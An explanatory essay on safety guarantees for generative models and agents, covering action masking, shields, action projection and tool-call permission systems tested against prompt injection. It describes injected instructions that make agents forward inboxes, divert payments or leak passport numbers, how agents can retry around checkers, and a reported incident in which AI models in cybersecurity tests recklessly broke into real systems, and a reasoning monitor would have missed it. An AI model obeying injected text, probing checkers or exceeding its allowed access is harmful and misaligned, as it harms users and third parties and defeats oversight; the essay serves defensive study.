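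The proof also needs F in a form that a computer can compare with the ranges. Kong and Chaudhuri used a suitable rule in another experiment, on a GAN trained on handwritten digits that sometimes left white marks along the edge of the picture. They forbade pictures whose edge pixels added up to more than a threshold. To check a region, a verifier would only have to add up the upper limits of those pixels. For a two-pixel edge, their edit reduced the forbidden mass from about 0.11% to 0.004% at best, so a proof would have failed for the edited model too. For a rule about nudity, F would again be only what a trained classifier recognises.

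*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) makes the problem manageable by studying straight lines between two latent vectors instead of whole regions. A layer of ReLUs bends a line into a chain of straight pieces, which a computer can compute exactly. When there are too many pieces, the method encloses some of them in boxes. It can also bound the share of the line on which a property holds. The paper uses this to check whether a classifier stays correct as a generated face turns, a change that a line describes naturally. But a line has zero probability under a Gaussian in two or more dimensions, so even proving that a million lines contain no forbidden outputs would leave the bound on the forbidden mass at 100%.

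Later work has covered whole regions by keeping the generator very small. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Katz, Corso and colleagues verified a system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. Their generator takes four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for other variation, and produces pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. Dividing each of the four ranges into 100 parts gives 100 million regions. StyleGAN's latent vector has 512 numbers, and splitting each of their ranges in two would already give more than 10¹⁵⁴ regions.

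## What carries over to the actions of an agent?

An agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result until it finishes its task or runs out of time. Some agents control robots or play games, and others are language models that use tools such as email or a bank account. An agent's policy corresponds to the generator, since it gives each action a probability π(a | s) in each state s. An output becomes an action or a sequence of actions, and F becomes a set of unsafe actions or forbidden outcomes. Nearly all the evidence comes from agents that were trained for a goal or given a task, but the safeguards act on the agent's actions just as they act on an unprompted sampler's outputs.

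A checker can reject a proposed action before the agent executes it and sample another, which is ordinary rejection sampling. It can't wait to reject a whole sequence at the end, because some executed actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The chance of a forbidden action also grows with the length of the task. If each executed action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being forbidden, a task of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one.

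The effect of an action also depends on the state of the world. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that finds a mug, fills it with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours the water on it. Only the last step does damage, and pouring the water on a houseplant would be harmless. Individually allowed steps can therefore produce a forbidden outcome within a single task, much as allowed outputs can across a batch.

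### Masking invalid actions

Action masking works the same way as token masking. Before the softmax, the safeguard replaces the score of each disallowed action with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, which makes its probability practically zero.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared masking with a common alternative, which lets the agent try invalid actions but deducts points for them. The agents learned to collect resources in μRTS, a simple strategy game. Each command must name the square of the unit that will carry it out, and usually only two squares held a suitable unit. A random choice of square is therefore valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 by 4 map, but only 0.35% of the time on a 24 by 24 map.

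Agents scored 40 points on every size of map with masking. With penalties, they reached 40 at only one setting on the smallest map and never averaged more than 1 on the larger maps. On the smallest map, the heaviest penalty produced agents that chose no invalid units but also collected nothing.

The mask has to stay in place after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed it, the average score fell to 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. On the largest map, about 150 commands per game, out of at most 200, named an invalid unit. This is probably because masking sets the gradient for a blocked action's score to zero, so training does not directly lower that score. Someone who receives only the weights therefore does not get the rule.

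### Avoiding states with no safe way out

Blocking only the actions that cause immediate harm isn't always enough. Suppose a drone has to cross the grid below, starting at B1. On each turn it must move one column to the right, either staying in its row or shifting up or down by one. An X marks a forbidden square.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | X | |
| **B** | start | | X | X | |
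| **C** | | | | | |

A mask that blocks only moves onto an X allows all three first moves. From A2, the only unblocked move leads to A3, where both moves end on an X. The mask blocks both, but the drone still has to move. If it chooses at random among the unblocked moves, it ends up in A3 half the time.

A shield avoids this trap by working backwards from the forbidden squares. It marks every X as unsafe, then repeatedly adds any square whose moves all lead to unsafe squares. The first pass adds A3. The second adds A2, because its two moves lead to A3 and B3. The third adds nothing, so the calculation stops. The shield then blocks every move onto an unsafe square, so the drone must go to B2 or C2, then to C3 and C4, and it always gets across.

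A similar calculation produces the table of states from which a text can still finish within its token limit. But a language model chooses every token itself, whereas an agent's environment also affects what happens next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the calculation as a game between the agent and its environment. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does.

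Suppose a gust of wind can push the drone up one row as it moves. From C3, flying straight ahead may now end in B4, so C3 is unsafe. That makes every square in column 3 unsafe, and therefore every square in columns 1 and 2. No shield can guarantee a crossing in this wind, so the operator shouldn't launch the drone.

Shields can also enforce rules about sequences of actions. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow or run dry. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in while nothing flows out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before the agent can close it. The shield therefore has to act before the tank is nearly full, and it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

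Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves at least one action available and blocks an action only if some environment consistent with its model could turn that action into a violation. The second property is the closest equivalent of fidelity, because the agent can follow any policy that is safe under the model. The shield can also correct the choices of an already trained agent.

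These guarantees hold only if the model of the environment includes everything that can happen. A shield computed from a model without gusts would allow the drone to fly from C3 to C4, and the drone could crash in a strong wind.

### Replacing an unsafe action or moving it to the nearest safe one

When an action is a number, such as a steering angle, a safeguard can replace an unsafe choice with the nearest safe one. This is called action projection, and it often uses the same barrier functions that keep a continuous sampler out of F. If the largest safe angle is 5 degrees, proposals of 6 and 20 degrees both become 5.

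In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared projection, masking and action replacement. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be chosen at random or by a backup controller and need not resemble the original. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor drone steady, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. All three methods prevented every violation, while agents without a safeguard still broke the limits after training had stabilized.

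On the quadrotor task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Krasowski and colleagues don't recommend projection unless a suitable set of equations is already available. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection without a solution. Projection also moved the system to the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions were available at the next step. The smallest correction may suit a finished picture better than an agent's action, because the agent has to continue from the resulting state.

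These results come from two small control problems, and newer work has found ways to improve projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, attribute much of the difficulty to action aliasing, where several unsafe proposals map to the same safe action. For example, proposals of 6 and 20 degrees both become 5 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show the learner that 6 was closer to being safe. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. At 0.1 points per degree, the penalty is 0.1 points for the 6-degree proposal and 1.5 for the 20-degree one.

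A developer can treat the projection as part of the environment or build it into the policy as a final layer. Aliasing does more harm in the second design, because the gradient loses the part that points across the boundary when it passes back through the projection. However, Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable remedies, the second design could match or outperform the first on a range of tasks.

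It is less clear which action an agent should learn from after a correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, the network that estimates future reward, on the action that was carried out. Krasowski and colleagues found that learning from the corrected action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. Learning from the originally proposed action, with a penalty added, worked best with both.

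All of these methods need a checker that never passes an unsafe action. Such a checker requires a reliable model of the system and is hard to compute for complicated systems. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build shields like those of Alshiekh and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of states. One exact method for continuous systems becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. Simpler checkers can be overcautious, and in the extreme case would never let a car leave the side of the road.

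### Permissions for agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. Each call names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email, usually in JSON. Token masking can guarantee that a call has the right format and names a real tool. Most systems check whether a call is allowed after the model has written it and before the tool runs.

Many tests of these systems use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack, according to *AGENTCAP* (2026), which presents one of the newer systems for authorising calls.

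Each rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a check and a response. The rule for the laptop applies whenever the robot is about to pour. It checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. Other responses include asking the user and telling the model to reconsider. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could control. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to Alice on Slack. The rules might allow the agent to read emails and to send Slack messages to Alice. If one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but Progent blocks the call because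 no rule allows it.

The agent may discover during a task that it needs other tools, so the language model can propose new rules. A logic solver then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they don't, they take effect automatically. If they do, someone has to approve them. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, controls how information moves between tools. It turns the user's request into a sequence of tool calls, written as a program in a restricted form of Python. Text that the agent reads later can supply values to this program but can't change its steps. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks this before a call. It could, for example, refuse to send a confidential file to an address taken from an unknown website.

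*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some features of Python, such as variables whose type can change, make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. Progent needs only a check between the agent and its tools.

Some later systems ask a language model to judge each call. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests one such gate. The table compares it with AgentSpec and Progent, showing results without and with each safeguard. The rows use different agents, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

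| Safeguard | Test | Successful attacks or hazards | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot | up to 78.6% → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Model-judged gate | AgentDojo, banking | 8.3% → 0% | 38.2% → 37.5% |
| Model-judged gate | AgentDojo, Slack | 23.8% → 2.9% | 21.9% → 16.2% |
| Model-judged gate | AgentDojo, office work | 0% → 0% | 26.4% → 16.3% |

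AgentSpec's result applies to hazards known in advance, because its rules were written from descriptions of the risks in the test. Rules that a language model wrote from a few examples caught only about 71% of the robot's hazardous cases.

In the results that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports, the agent completed three fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks with Progent than without it. During attacks, it completed more tasks with Progent, 61.3% compared with 54.0%, presumably because fewer attacks distracted it. In these tests, every proposed new permission was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether its rules are correct and complete.

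The model-judged gate shows how much a less precise safeguard can interfere with an agent's work. Across the whole benchmark, it reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 out of 949, but only by intervening in 78% of calls. On the office tasks, it made the agent much less useful and had no security benefit, because none of the attacks had succeeded without it.

A precise check can help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short programs that compare a call's arguments with the current contents of a database. Blocking mistaken calls helps because some of them would change the database in a way that makes the task impossible to finish.

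### Why a permitted call can still do harm

A tool call may have the right format, name an approved tool and still have a forbidden effect. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, these checks reduced the measured attack success rate from 46.5% to zero with one model and from 44.1% to zero with another. But attackers still diverted some payments to people the user had paid before, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks.

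In nine of the office tests with one model, the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. In a travel test, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The written policy did not forbid this, so the check let it through.

The difference between rules about form and rules about meaning also applies here, but the meaning of a call depends on events outside it. A payment of $900 to a landlord looks the same whether the tenant or an attacker asked for it. A check can catch a second payment only if it has a record that the tenant has already paid this month's rent. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options.

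A persistent agent may also find a gap in the checker. After blocking a call, Progent normally returns an error message with an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This helps with ordinary tasks, but it also gives an agent pursuing something harmful more chances to succeed. If a checker misses 2% of harmful calls and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed about a third of the time. An exact rule always blocks the same call, but the agent may find a different call with the same effect.

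*AIRGuard* (2026) reports that its system fails mainly when it does not recognise an attack. Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack avoid this problem.

### A boundary that nobody had checked

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Models broke into the systems of real organisations while trying to complete the exercises. An action that was acceptable inside the exercise was forbidden outside it, so whether it belonged to F depended on whether the models were cut off from the internet, which the testers had assumed without checking.

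The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, so the network restriction would have been the only firm boundary, but it was not in place. A shield computed from a wrong model of the environment would fail for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July. The company then attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to disregard considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

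In the most serious case, later experiments gave the model clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested a monitor that looks for harmful behaviour in a model's reasoning. It would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

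The incidents were also hard to find. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the fourth incident while gathering records for an outside evaluator. A later scan of about 481 million records found no other cases of similar severity.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A network that can reach only the machines in the exercise works whatever the model believes about its surroundings. Testers can check the isolation before each run by trying to contact an outside address. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, similarly treats the language model as an unreliable decision-maker and relies on a separate part of the system to enforce the rules.

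### Lists of allowed actions and safe defaults

Unlike a list of allowed actions, a list of forbidden actions permits anything its writers didn't anticipate. For example, a rule that looks for the usual command for deleting files will miss a script that overwrites them with blanks. Harm caused by a gap in a forbidden list may go unnoticed, whereas a gap in an allowed list makes the agent fail at a legitimate task, and the user is likely to complain, which alerts the operator.

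A list of allowed actions is also easier to review, because a person can examine 30 permitted commands but can't write down every harmful one. The reviewer still has to consider what each command could do in different states and in combination with the others, as the diverted payments show.

The list of allowed calls has to be detailed enough for the task. One defence that Shi and colleagues compared with Progent selects which tools an agent may use but doesn't restrict their arguments. If a task requires sending one email, this defence has to allow emails to anyone or block email altogether. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks. A list of forbidden calls can still be useful alongside a list of allowed ones. Progent applies its forbid rules first, so an organisation can ban certain calls whatever the user's task requires.

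Any of these safeguards may rule out every action. If action masking then replaces every score with −100 million, the scores are all equal and the softmax gives every action the same probability, so the agent chooses at random from all the actions, including the fatal ones. The software has to detect this case and switch to a default action.

A text or picture generator can return nothing, but a car in the fast lane can't safely stop. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that, when no safe action remains, switches to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Krasowski and colleagues describe a more general method that checks a whole plan ending in a safe state before the system takes the first step. If the system can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one.

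Blocking a tool call usually leaves everything as it was, so a software agent can report an error, ask the user or stop. Blocking is less safe in the middle of a task. If an agent cancels a flight and then isn't allowed to book the replacement, the traveller has no flight. The agent is in the same position as the drone in A3. The safeguard should have checked that the agent could make the new booking before allowing it to cancel the old one.
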